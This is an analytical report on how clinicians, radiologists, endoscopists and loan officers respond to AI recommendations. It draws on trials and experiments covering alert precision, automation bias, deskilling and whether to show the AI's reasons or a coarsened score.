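Agweyu and colleagues' trial, published in June 2026, tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. The trial was much more independent of OpenAI than the first study, but not fully independent of Penda, since several authors worked there and two held stock options.

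In the trial, 103 officers treated 9,691 patients with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients treated with the tool and 2.0% of those treated without it.

Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers reversed the result, making the odds of failure 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. But the benefit appears only after adjustment and even then isn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the tool helps.

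The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest improvement in rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service.

The review of officers' notes again favoured AI Consult, with better ratings for both diagnoses and treatment plans. Yet the trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions it measured separately, such as the correct use of antibiotics for fever or treatment of high blood pressure. This makes it more plausible that some of the gain in both studies was in the notes rather than in the care. It is also possible that most primary care patients recover whatever the officer does, so fewer errors have little effect on the failure rate.

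Two features of the trial may have reduced the measured benefit. Penda introduced no extra incentives to use the tool. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult.

### Precision, timing and effort

AI Consult's red warnings were right much more often than the sepsis alerts were. The table compares how common the problem was with and without a warning. For AI Consult, it compares visits that ended red with visits that ended green.

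| Warning | Problem present with a warning | Problem present without one |
|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan | 12% | 5% |
| Epic version 2, Michigan | 13% | 2% |
| Epic version 2, MetroHealth in Cleveland | 20% | 1% |
| AI Consult, diagnosis errors | 46% | 21% |
| AI Consult, treatment errors | 68% | 34% |

Most of the difference comes from how common the problems are. At MetroHealth, an alert meant that sepsis was about 20 times as likely, but sepsis was so rare that four out of five flagged patients didn't have it. A red treatment warning from AI Consult meant that an error was only twice as likely. But treatment errors were so common that physicians found at least one in two-thirds of the visits with a red warning, though not necessarily the one the AI had flagged. When a condition is rare, even a much better model will produce mostly false alarms. AI Consult's warnings about tests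 were no use by this measure, because errors were about as common in red visits as in green ones.

A warning also has to come while the professional can still act on it easily. Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Running the check whenever the officer finished a part of the record solved this, but only for officers who wrote their notes during the visit. Penda had to coach those who wrote them afterwards. A sepsis alert, by contrast, may arrive when the signs are ambiguous, so a nurse who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether it is a false alarm or several hours early.

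#### Getting staff to respond

In the first month at Penda, officers had been trained and could see the warnings, but treatment errors were only 4% lower than in the other group, which could have been chance. Penda then began an active rollout. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, managers discussed real cases in which a red warning had improved care, and each officer saw how their own left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. In the following weeks, treatment errors were 13% lower than in the other group.

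The rollout probably contributed to the improvement, but the study can't show how much. During the first month Penda was also fixing slow responses and adjusting the warnings, and officers were gaining practice. No group had the improved software without the coaching. Some officers didn't respond to any of this, and those with the highest left-in-red rates got worse towards the end.

The typical visit also lasted longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. That works out at roughly 48 extra minutes of an officer's time for each treatment error avoided. In the randomised trial, however, the median visit was 11 minutes in both groups.

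When the four American health systems moved to version 2 of the sepsis model, the only change to their workflow was which model triggered the alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse check the patient or the team discuss the alert before anyone acts on it. This suits a system whose alerts are mostly false, because it makes each alert easier to check instead of pressing clinicians to obey it.

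Penda's approach would be risky for sepsis alerts. Officers improve their left-in-red rate by clearing warnings, whether or not the warnings are right. By the end of the study, the most responsive tenth of officers left almost no visits in red, so they were overriding very few warnings, including wrong ones. That may be acceptable when about 4% of the warnings are unsafe. If a hospital put the same pressure on clinicians to act on alerts that are wrong 80% or 90% of the time, many patients would receive antibiotics they didn't need.

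## Routine use over time in breast screening and colonoscopy

Penda's officers responded to warnings differently after a few months with AI Consult. Doctors who read images with AI every day may also change, either by learning when the software is reliable or by searching less carefully themselves. Evidence on this comes from a large Swedish trial of breast screening and studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

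### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether one is enough for most women if an AI sorts the scans first. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

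The radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to finish reading before turning on the AI's marks on the image. For about the riskiest 1%, they were supposed to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so a single radiologist read the examinations of about 92% of the women in the AI group.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
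|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled (false positives) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

In a randomised trial within an ordinary screening programme, AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives.

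The last row of the table comes from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% reduction could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher), but the trial's aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

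Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The difference probably overstates how many more dangerous cancers screening caught with AI. Randomised groups of this size should contain similar numbers of cancers, yet the AI group had 420 in total and the other group 355. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Of the 65 extra cancers, some are probably ones that double reading would have found at a later round, and some may never have caused harm. Part of the excess may also be due to chance.

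Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early could well help. But cases of the least aggressive grade of invasive cancer increased the most, from 67 to 100. The trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in this way.

### How often the radiologists corrected the AI

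MASAI tested the AI's score, the number of readers, the marks on the image and the radiologists' decisions together. A screening programme that adopts all of these, with similar staff and patients, has good reason to expect similar results. The results don't show what share of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, though, because good overall results could come from radiologists correcting many errors or from an AI that made few.

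The AI placed 655 examinations in the extra-high-risk group. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they overrode the AI about 400 times. Hernström and colleagues see this as a reason for radiologists to have the final decision. The overrides must have spared many healthy women a recall. But radiologists may also have dismissed some cancers that the AI had found, and the recall rate alone can't show whether they did. Researchers could find out by following up the women who weren't recalled.

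Missed cancers are a bigger concern with a single reader. MASAI's designers wanted the AI's risk score to influence the radiologists, hoping they would recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. This deliberately uses automation bias. It should help on average if the scores are good, but a low score can also lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer, which is an omission error.

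Norwegian data give a rough estimate of the share of cancers that only one radiologist would read under MASAI's rules. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, which leaves about 13% for a single radiologist. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5%.

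*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 949 cancers found by double reading, of which 69 had an AI score below 10. In 21 of the 69, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the examination. A single reader chosen at random from the two would have missed about 10 of these cancers, or 1% of all 949. An arrangement that finds more cancers elsewhere can easily offset a loss of that size. But the Norwegian radiologists read the images without seeing a low AI score that might have reassured them, so the loss could be larger in practice.

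#### Keeping the score hidden

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's findings from the radiologists during the first reading, so a low score couldn't reassure them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI as an independent reader. An examination with a high enough score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. AuntMinnie reports that one radiologist plus the AI performed about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives.

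Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, in which a single radiologist with AI detected only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from giving radiologists the AI's information as they read, or from different software. No trial has directly compared showing radiologists this information during reading with hiding it, so it is unclear whether a programme that hides the score to protect independent judgement loses some of the benefit.

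#### Changes during the trial

The benefit seems to have grown as MASAI went on. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a gain of about 20%. The gain over the whole trial was 29%, which implies a gain of roughly 60% among the last quarter of the women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI and trusted it more as they heard the results for women they had recalled. This is plausible, but the last quarter contained only about 150 cancers, so chance could explain the change.

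It is harder to tell whether the radiologists became worse at reading without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If working with the AI had made them less thorough in sessions without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the comparison group, and the AI would have looked better than it was. Detection without AI was 5.1 per 1,000 at the interim analysis and 5.0 over the whole trial, which shows no sign of a steep decline, but random variation would hide a modest one.

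### Polish endoscopists with the AI switched off

A colonoscopy study tested for such a decline directly. Doctors who perform colonoscopies, called endoscopists, look for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless removed. The AI marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

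Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the AI was on, so the endoscopists regularly worked with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each clinic after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

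| | Procedures | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. A commentary quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025) called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on a tool. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

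### Did AI cause the fall?

The fall is unlikely to be chance alone, but the AI wasn't the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures eligible for the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. The endoscopists' work had also changed, though they weren't necessarily busier, since the new procedures replaced screening ones.

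Budzyń and colleagues point out that more of the patients were men in the second period, which should have raised detection. Patients in that period were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 and over, and the reason for the procedure was unknown for more than a third of patients, so important differences could remain.

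Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20%. Starting from 28.4%, that would give roughly 34%, but the Polish endoscopists reached only 25.3% with the AI's help. Detection was therefore lower than expected both with and without the AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but less careful endoscopists could also explain the pattern, because the AI can only mark a growth that the endoscopist has brought into view.

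The decline also differed greatly between women and men. Five of the 19 endoscopists were women, and their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could have been chance. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, and a group that starts with an unusually high rate often moves back towards the average anyway. Budzyń and colleagues make the same point about the clinics that started with high rates.

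Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time is an unlikely explanation because such experienced endoscopists wouldn't change much in a few months. The same reasoning counts against the idea that they lost a skill in three months after an average of almost 28 years in practice. A change in attention is more believable. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused without the AI, and cite an experiment in which eye movements decreased when AI was on. A lapse in attention might be quick to reverse, without the retraining that a lost skill would need. The clinics had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were taking less care.

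Whether patients were harmed is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was 0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful decline, but there was no sign of one.

#### The critics and the reply

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the same title as the study, accept that endoscopists changed but describe the change as "skill reallocation". On this view, an endoscopist who leaves some of the searching to the AI can spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. The Polish data offer little support for this. An endoscopist who exposed more of the bowel should have found more adenomas with the AI on, and detection was lower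 than before the AI arrived.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori were more cautious than much of the coverage. They called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also repeated the original paper's concern that if using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, trials in which the same people work with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. This concern could also apply to the comparison group in MASAI.

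### Longer studies of colonoscopy

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study in Japan, found no such decline. It followed a hospital that had installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI was installed continued to improve in the rooms without it. Those who had started lower neither improved nor declined.

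This period is much longer than three months, and *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 endoscopists. But the study took place at one hospital and didn't randomise patients. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI. Endoscopists may also improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software.

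Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest a different danger based on the same data, which is that the AI draws endoscopists' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% of the results without AI and 0.7% with it, and advanced growths showed a similar pattern.

The counts are less alarming than the percentages. *Reply to Henry and East*, from the Japanese team, reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. In a group of 2,356 patients, 31 cancers would be 1.3%, not 1.8%. The percentages make more sense as shares of the growths found. If they are, the AI group's figure is lower partly because the AI found more small growths. Severely abnormal adenomas were almost equally common in the two groups, at 79 and 72. The gap in cancers is still large, but the cancers averaged two centimetres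 across, and the team argues that growths of this size are hard to miss with or without AI. If so, the two groups of patients probably differed in ways that the matching didn't capture.

The 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found no gain or loss of skill. The Polish result is therefore a reason to monitor how well endoscopists perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that using AI weakens their unaided performance.

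Part of the inconsistency may come from differences in how doctors use the software. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert. Mid-career endoscopists searched for themselves and learned to ignore false alarms, while most late-career endoscopists stopped using the AI. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish a general pattern, but if this one holds, the doctors with the least experience of working unaided rely on the AI most.

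### Why a loss of skill would weaken the safeguard

A professional needs their own judgement to compare with the AI's. An endoscopist who no longer searches carefully can still respond to a mark on the screen, but is unlikely to notice a growth the AI hasn't marked.

Suppose patients have 100 growths and the AI marks 80 of them. The endoscopist removes all 80 and finds 10 of the other 20, for a total of 90. A few years later, the endoscopist finds only 5 of every 20 growths the AI misses. The total has dropped from 90 to 85, which a clinic might attribute to chance, but the endoscopist's catch rate for the AI's misses has halved from 50% to 25%. The loss becomes obvious only when the software fails or is unavailable.

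Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial warning that AI could hide trainees' weaknesses until it is removed.

Having one radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms could add to the risk in breast screening, because a second radiologist might catch the first one's mistake. If a programme adopts MASAI's arrangement and keeps all its radiologists, each will read about 44% fewer screening mammograms and get less practice. If it employs fewer radiologists, each can keep reading as many, but the programme will have fewer people to read mammograms if the AI stops working.

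Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well clinicians perform with and without it. In the example above, such records would show the decline long before the software failed. If the AI does improve detection, patients examined during these sessions will miss that benefit. Simulated cases would avoid this problem, but clinicians may be more careful in a test than at work.

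## Loan evaluators and how the recommendation is shown

A lender can also try to help its professionals catch more of the AI's mistakes by changing what they see. It can add information by listing the AI's reasons next to the recommendation, or remove information by replacing an exact score with a yes or no. Experiments with loan professionals have found benefits from both.

Heat maps gave little help to hospital clinicians. In lending, an explanation can instead list facts, such as a missed payment or a recent job change, that the evaluator can look up in the application.

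### Showing the AI's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an AI assessed loan applications together. The experiment had four conditions, which varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the AI's reasons. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, by the editors of the journal issue that carried the paper, reports that the evaluators and the AI together did better than either alone in all four. That is unusual, because in the pooled studies the combination typically did worse than the better of the two alone.

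Tian Lu explained in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with his university's ASU News, that the gain came from evaluators correcting a fairly small number of the AI's mistakes. The AI was already highly accurate, so in most cases they did best to follow it. Seeing the AI's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but it made their overrides more accurate.

For example, suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 applications and evaluators override it 60 times. Without the reasons, 35 overrides correct an error and 25 introduce one, which leaves 90 errors. With the reasons, evaluators again make 60 overrides, but 45 correct an error and 15 introduce one, which leaves 70. They now catch 45% of the AI's errors instead of 35%, and wrongly override 1.7% of its correct recommendations instead of 2.8%, but a bank that tracked only the number of overrides would see no change.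 General scepticism tends to raise both rates, so a display that helps evaluators catch more errors while making fewer wrongful overrides is much more valuable.

#### Reasons that contradict each other

Overrides were most likely to improve the decision when the AI contradicted itself, meaning that the factors it highlighted didn't fit together.

Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a three-month loan and the AI recommends refusal. It lists "six loans in two years" as a sign of high risk and "long record of repayment" as a sign of low risk. Both refer to the same six loans, so the evaluator checks the loan history. If the shopkeeper borrowed before each holiday season to buy stock and repaid the loans from sales, the frequent borrowing is harmless and the evaluator should approve. If she took out each loan to pay off the one before, the AI was right to recommend refusal. The contradiction gave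 the evaluator a reason to check the history, and the evaluator would not have seen it if the AI had shown only its recommendation.

The researchers varied what evaluators saw, although ASU News introduces the experiment as evidence that loan officers do better when encouraged to question the AI. Lu says too much disagreement made decisions worse. Wang, Zhang and Lu also found that evaluators disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the AI's, and that these differences didn't improve the results. A bank that simply told its staff to be more sceptical would therefore be trying something the experiment didn't test, and could easily do harm.

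The role of contradictions is less certain than the effect of showing reasons, because the four versions of the task didn't vary how often the AI contradicted itself. Applications that produce contradictory reasons may just be ones the AI often gets wrong. Even then, a lender could automatically send those applications for a closer look.

#### Who gained

Creditworthy applicants seem to have benefited most. According to ASU News, evaluators working with the AI wrongly refused fewer people, without a significant increase in approvals of people who later defaulted. Lu calls this fairer because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. But fairness in this sense is different from equal treatment, since wrongful refusals could fall by the same amount for men and women and leave any gap between them unchanged.

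An increase in defaults that isn't statistically significant could still matter to the lender. If a default costs $600 and a repaid loan earns $100, one extra default cancels the profit from six repaid loans to applicants the AI would have refused. Lu gives the direction of the two changes but not their size, so his account doesn't show whether the lender made more money.

### Explanations need something to check them against

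In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) describe a related two-stage experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had, whether evaluators worked with the AI, and whether the AI's explanations were available.

Loan evaluators didn't improve on the AI's decisions when they had extensive information but no explanations, or explanations but less information. When they had both extensive information and explanations, the default rate was significantly lower than when the AI decided alone.

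Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking. Evaluators connected newly prominent facts with others that they might have overlooked, and some of these connections could correct the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI recommends refusal partly because the applicant has just moved house. An evaluator with a short file can't tell whether the move is a bad sign, and one with a long file but no explanation may never think about the move. An evaluator with a long file and an explanation can check the employment record and find that the applicant moved for a better-paid job.

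This fits the earlier argument that an explanation helps when it makes a wrong answer easy to check, but adds that the professional needs enough information to check it. A bank that adds explanations to its software while cutting the loan file to a one-page summary may get little benefit from them.

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether evaluators add value without explanations or extensive information. This may be because Lu and Zhang measure success by the default rate, which covers only people who received a loan. Approving a sound applicant whom the AI would have refused barely changes that rate, even though it corrects the kind of error that became less common in the other experiment. Lu and Zhang worked on both papers, and the designs are similar, so the second experiment is not fully independent support for the first.

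Having both extensive information and explanations also narrowed gender gaps, which Lu and Zhang interpret as reduced gender bias. This doesn't necessarily mean that women received more loans, because reducing a bias in favour of women helps men. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, studied a microlending platform where evaluators favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about women's creditworthiness.

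### Explanations that make decisions worse

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used an AI to predict which jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. One group of counsellors also saw how much each fact about the jobseeker had contributed to the prediction. These explanations worsened some of their decisions. Wan and colleagues argue that when an explanation conflicts with what a counsellor already believes, it can draw attention away from other relevant facts.

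The same could happen in lending. An evaluator who believes that self-employed people are risky might fixate on an explanation that counts self-employment in the applicant's favour and forget to check the applicant's debts. Here the AI's reasons are consistent with each other and conflict only with the evaluator's belief. Because that belief may be wrong, this conflict is a weaker reason to override the AI than a contradiction among its reasons would be.

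A much simpler explanation may be enough. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own information was valuable and too little when it wasn't.

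Suppose a loan evaluator always gives the AI's estimate 70% of the weight. The AI puts the risk of default at 20% and the evaluator puts it at 50%, so the evaluator settles on 29%. That is probably too low if the evaluator's higher figure comes from a court judgment missing from the AI's data, and probably too high if it comes from the same income figures the AI already used. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm considered helped them tell these situations apart. A lender could do the same with a short list of inputs next to each recommendation, without explaining how the AI weighed them.

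### Hiding the exact score

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested the opposite approach of showing loan professionals less information. Coarsening a score means replacing the exact number with one of a few broad categories.

Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each made 60 decisions online, using simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan the borrower repaid on time or refusing one the borrower didn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong trained an AI on Home Credit's repayment records to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying on time. They then varied what participants saw: no AI score, the exact probability, or only whether it was above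 a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

Specialists who saw only whether the AI's probability passed 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact probability, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. Showing the exact probability therefore added only about 2 points. The 50% threshold also did better than the other two thresholds, so the benefit didn't come from simplicity alone. Specialists decided about 7% faster with the 50% signal than with the exact probability. When they could choose, more than half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the exact probability.

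#### How less information can improve a decision

Among applicants with the same AI score, a specialist's opinion didn't help predict who would repay. The best strategy was therefore to approve everyone above a certain score and refuse everyone below it.

The right cut-off depends on what each outcome is worth. If p is the chance of repayment, approving a loan is worthwhile when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, which means when

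p > loss / (loss + gain)

The bonus was the same for both kinds of correct decision, so the cut-off for approving a loan in the experiment was a 50% chance of repayment. For a bank that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the cut-off would be 90%. If that bank used the 50% cut-off, it would approve far too many bad loans.

Specialists who saw the exact probability combined it with their own impression of the application, although the AI had already taken the same facts into account. Agarwal and colleagues inferred this kind of double-counting among radiologists.

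Suppose a specialist always takes the midpoint between their own impression and the AI's estimate. Suppose also that scores above 50% average 80% and scores below 50% average 25%, and that the specialist uses these averages when the exact score is hidden. The table shows the specialist's final estimate of the chance of repayment for three imaginary applicants.

| AI's score | Specialist's own impression | Final estimate, exact score shown | Final estimate, only "above" or "below" shown | Best decision |
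|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30% | 47.5%, refuse | 55%, approve | Approve |
| 35% | 70% | 52.5%, approve | 47.5%, refuse | Refuse |
| 95% | 10% | 52.5%, approve | 45%, refuse | Approve |

The first applicant should get the loan, but a score of 65% isn't high enough to overcome the specialist's doubts. If the specialist sees only "above 50%", this applicant is grouped with others who scored 80% or 90%, so the specialist treats the recommendation as stronger and approves the loan. The reverse happens with the second applicant.

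For the third applicant, hiding the exact score causes a mistake, because 95% would have persuaded a very doubtful specialist but "above 50%" doesn't. Coarsening improves overall accuracy only if cases like the first two are more common than cases like the third, so Dreyfuss and Hoong had to test it in an experiment.

The other thresholds are less useful because they group applicants who need different decisions. "Above 30%" includes people with a 40% chance of repaying, whom the specialist should refuse, and "below 70%" includes people with a 60% chance, whom the specialist should approve.

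Coarsening the score would not help someone who combined the evidence perfectly. It would not hurt them in this experiment either, because knowing which side of 50% the score was on was enough to make the best decision. But if they knew something about the applicant that the AI didn't, they would need the exact score to judge whether their own information outweighed it.

#### The overrides that remained

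The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between specialists who saw the exact probability and an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker was therefore roughly 10 points above those specialists and about 6 points above the ones who saw only whether the score passed 50%. An ideal decision-maker in this setting would follow the AI every time, so the remaining overrides account for roughly those 6 points.

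Specialists with less experience did worse without the AI but improved more with it, apparently because they were more willing to rely on it. In the Dratsch mammography experiment, by contrast, very experienced radiologists corrected more of the wrong suggestions. Independent judgement is useful to professionals who can recognise an error, but the specialists in this experiment had no way to do that. Men and women performed similarly without the AI, but men improved nearly four times as much with it. Dreyfuss and Hoong again point to differences in willingness to rely on the advice.

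A personal threshold for each specialist would add another estimated 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. The estimate comes from a statistical model of past decisions, and a lender would need to test it on new ones.

#### How far the result carries over to a bank

These decisions were hypothetical and carried only small rewards. A specialist who risks approving a bad loan at work may be more reluctant to follow a "yes" without seeing the number behind it.

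The applications also came only from people whom Home Credit had originally approved, because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that this would distort their comparison of displays only if it changed how specialists responded to one display relative to another, which they consider unlikely. That seems reasonable, but the specialists might have been more useful with a wider range of applicants, including some unlike those in the AI's training data.

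A 2025 experiment by Agarwal and other co-authors, cited by Dreyfuss and Hoong, found no benefit from coarsening when online participants checked facts. The task, the participants and the form of coarsening all differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the result. Still, a lender shouldn't assume a simpler display will help.

Many mortgage lenders already use automated recommendations. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders, provide underwriting systems that sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". The lender must still verify the borrower's documents and remains liable for loans that break the rules. Unlike Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists, an underwriter has an incentive to follow a favourable recommendation even when they doubt that the borrower will repay, because it makes the loan easier to sell.

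### When to show more and when to show less

A professional's value as a check on AI depends mainly on whether they can tell which recommendations are wrong. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists could not. If the AI correctly gives each of 100 applicants a 65% chance of repaying, about 35 will not repay on time, but nothing in the applications shows which 35. Refusing any one applicant is therefore more likely to be a mistake than a correction. The evaluators in the disagreement experiment could sometimes detect the AI's errors, and the reasons shown on the screen helped them.

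Each display could therefore do harm in the other setting. In the disagreement experiment, evaluators who got a recommendation without reasons couldn't see its contradictions, and their overrides were less accurate. Listing reasons might have given Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists more grounds to override the AI without making their overrides more accurate. Dreyfuss and Hoong didn't test this, because none of their displays included reasons.

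Dreyfuss and Hoong expect the situation they studied to become more common as AI systems use more of the data that people see. But their specialists saw only part of a written application, whereas a loan officer who interviews the applicant may have soft information that the AI lacks.

A lender can test whether its officers know something the AI doesn't. The officers record a judgement on a sample of applications before seeing the AI's score. Among applicants with similar scores, the lender later compares repayment by those the officers would have approved and those they would have rejected. Suppose 400 applicants score about 60%, and the officers would approve half of them. If 70% of that half repay and only 50% of the others do, the officers know something the AI doesn't, and the lender has good reason to show them more than a yes or no. If about 60% of each half repay, the officers' doubts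 about these applicants don't help predict repayment, and a yes-or-no display is the better choice.

The test costs money, because the lender has to make loans to some people its officers wanted to refuse. Its results may also differ between groups of applicants. For example, officers might spot the AI's mistakes about shopkeepers with irregular incomes but not improve on its recommendations for people on a steady salary.

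## Loan officers who can change the AI's terms

Unlike Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists, many loan officers can question the applicant and change the terms of the loan. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company whose officers do both after seeing an AI's recommendation.

### A lender that brought its officers back

The company is based in Zhejiang province and lends to small business owners. Loan officers decided every application from 2016 to 2020, and an AI decided every application from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers from other financial institutions and gave them the final decision. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more the AI could charge to make up for high risk. The company also wanted to reach a wider range of businesses, for which soft information was likely to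 matter more.

The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer sets the final terms and writes down the reasons, including anything new from the meeting.

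Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024:

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

The officers lent more, for longer and at lower rates than the AI recommended, and the AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. They were changing the company's lending as a whole, whereas ASU News reports that the evaluators in the experiment on the AI's reasons made their gains through targeted corrections.

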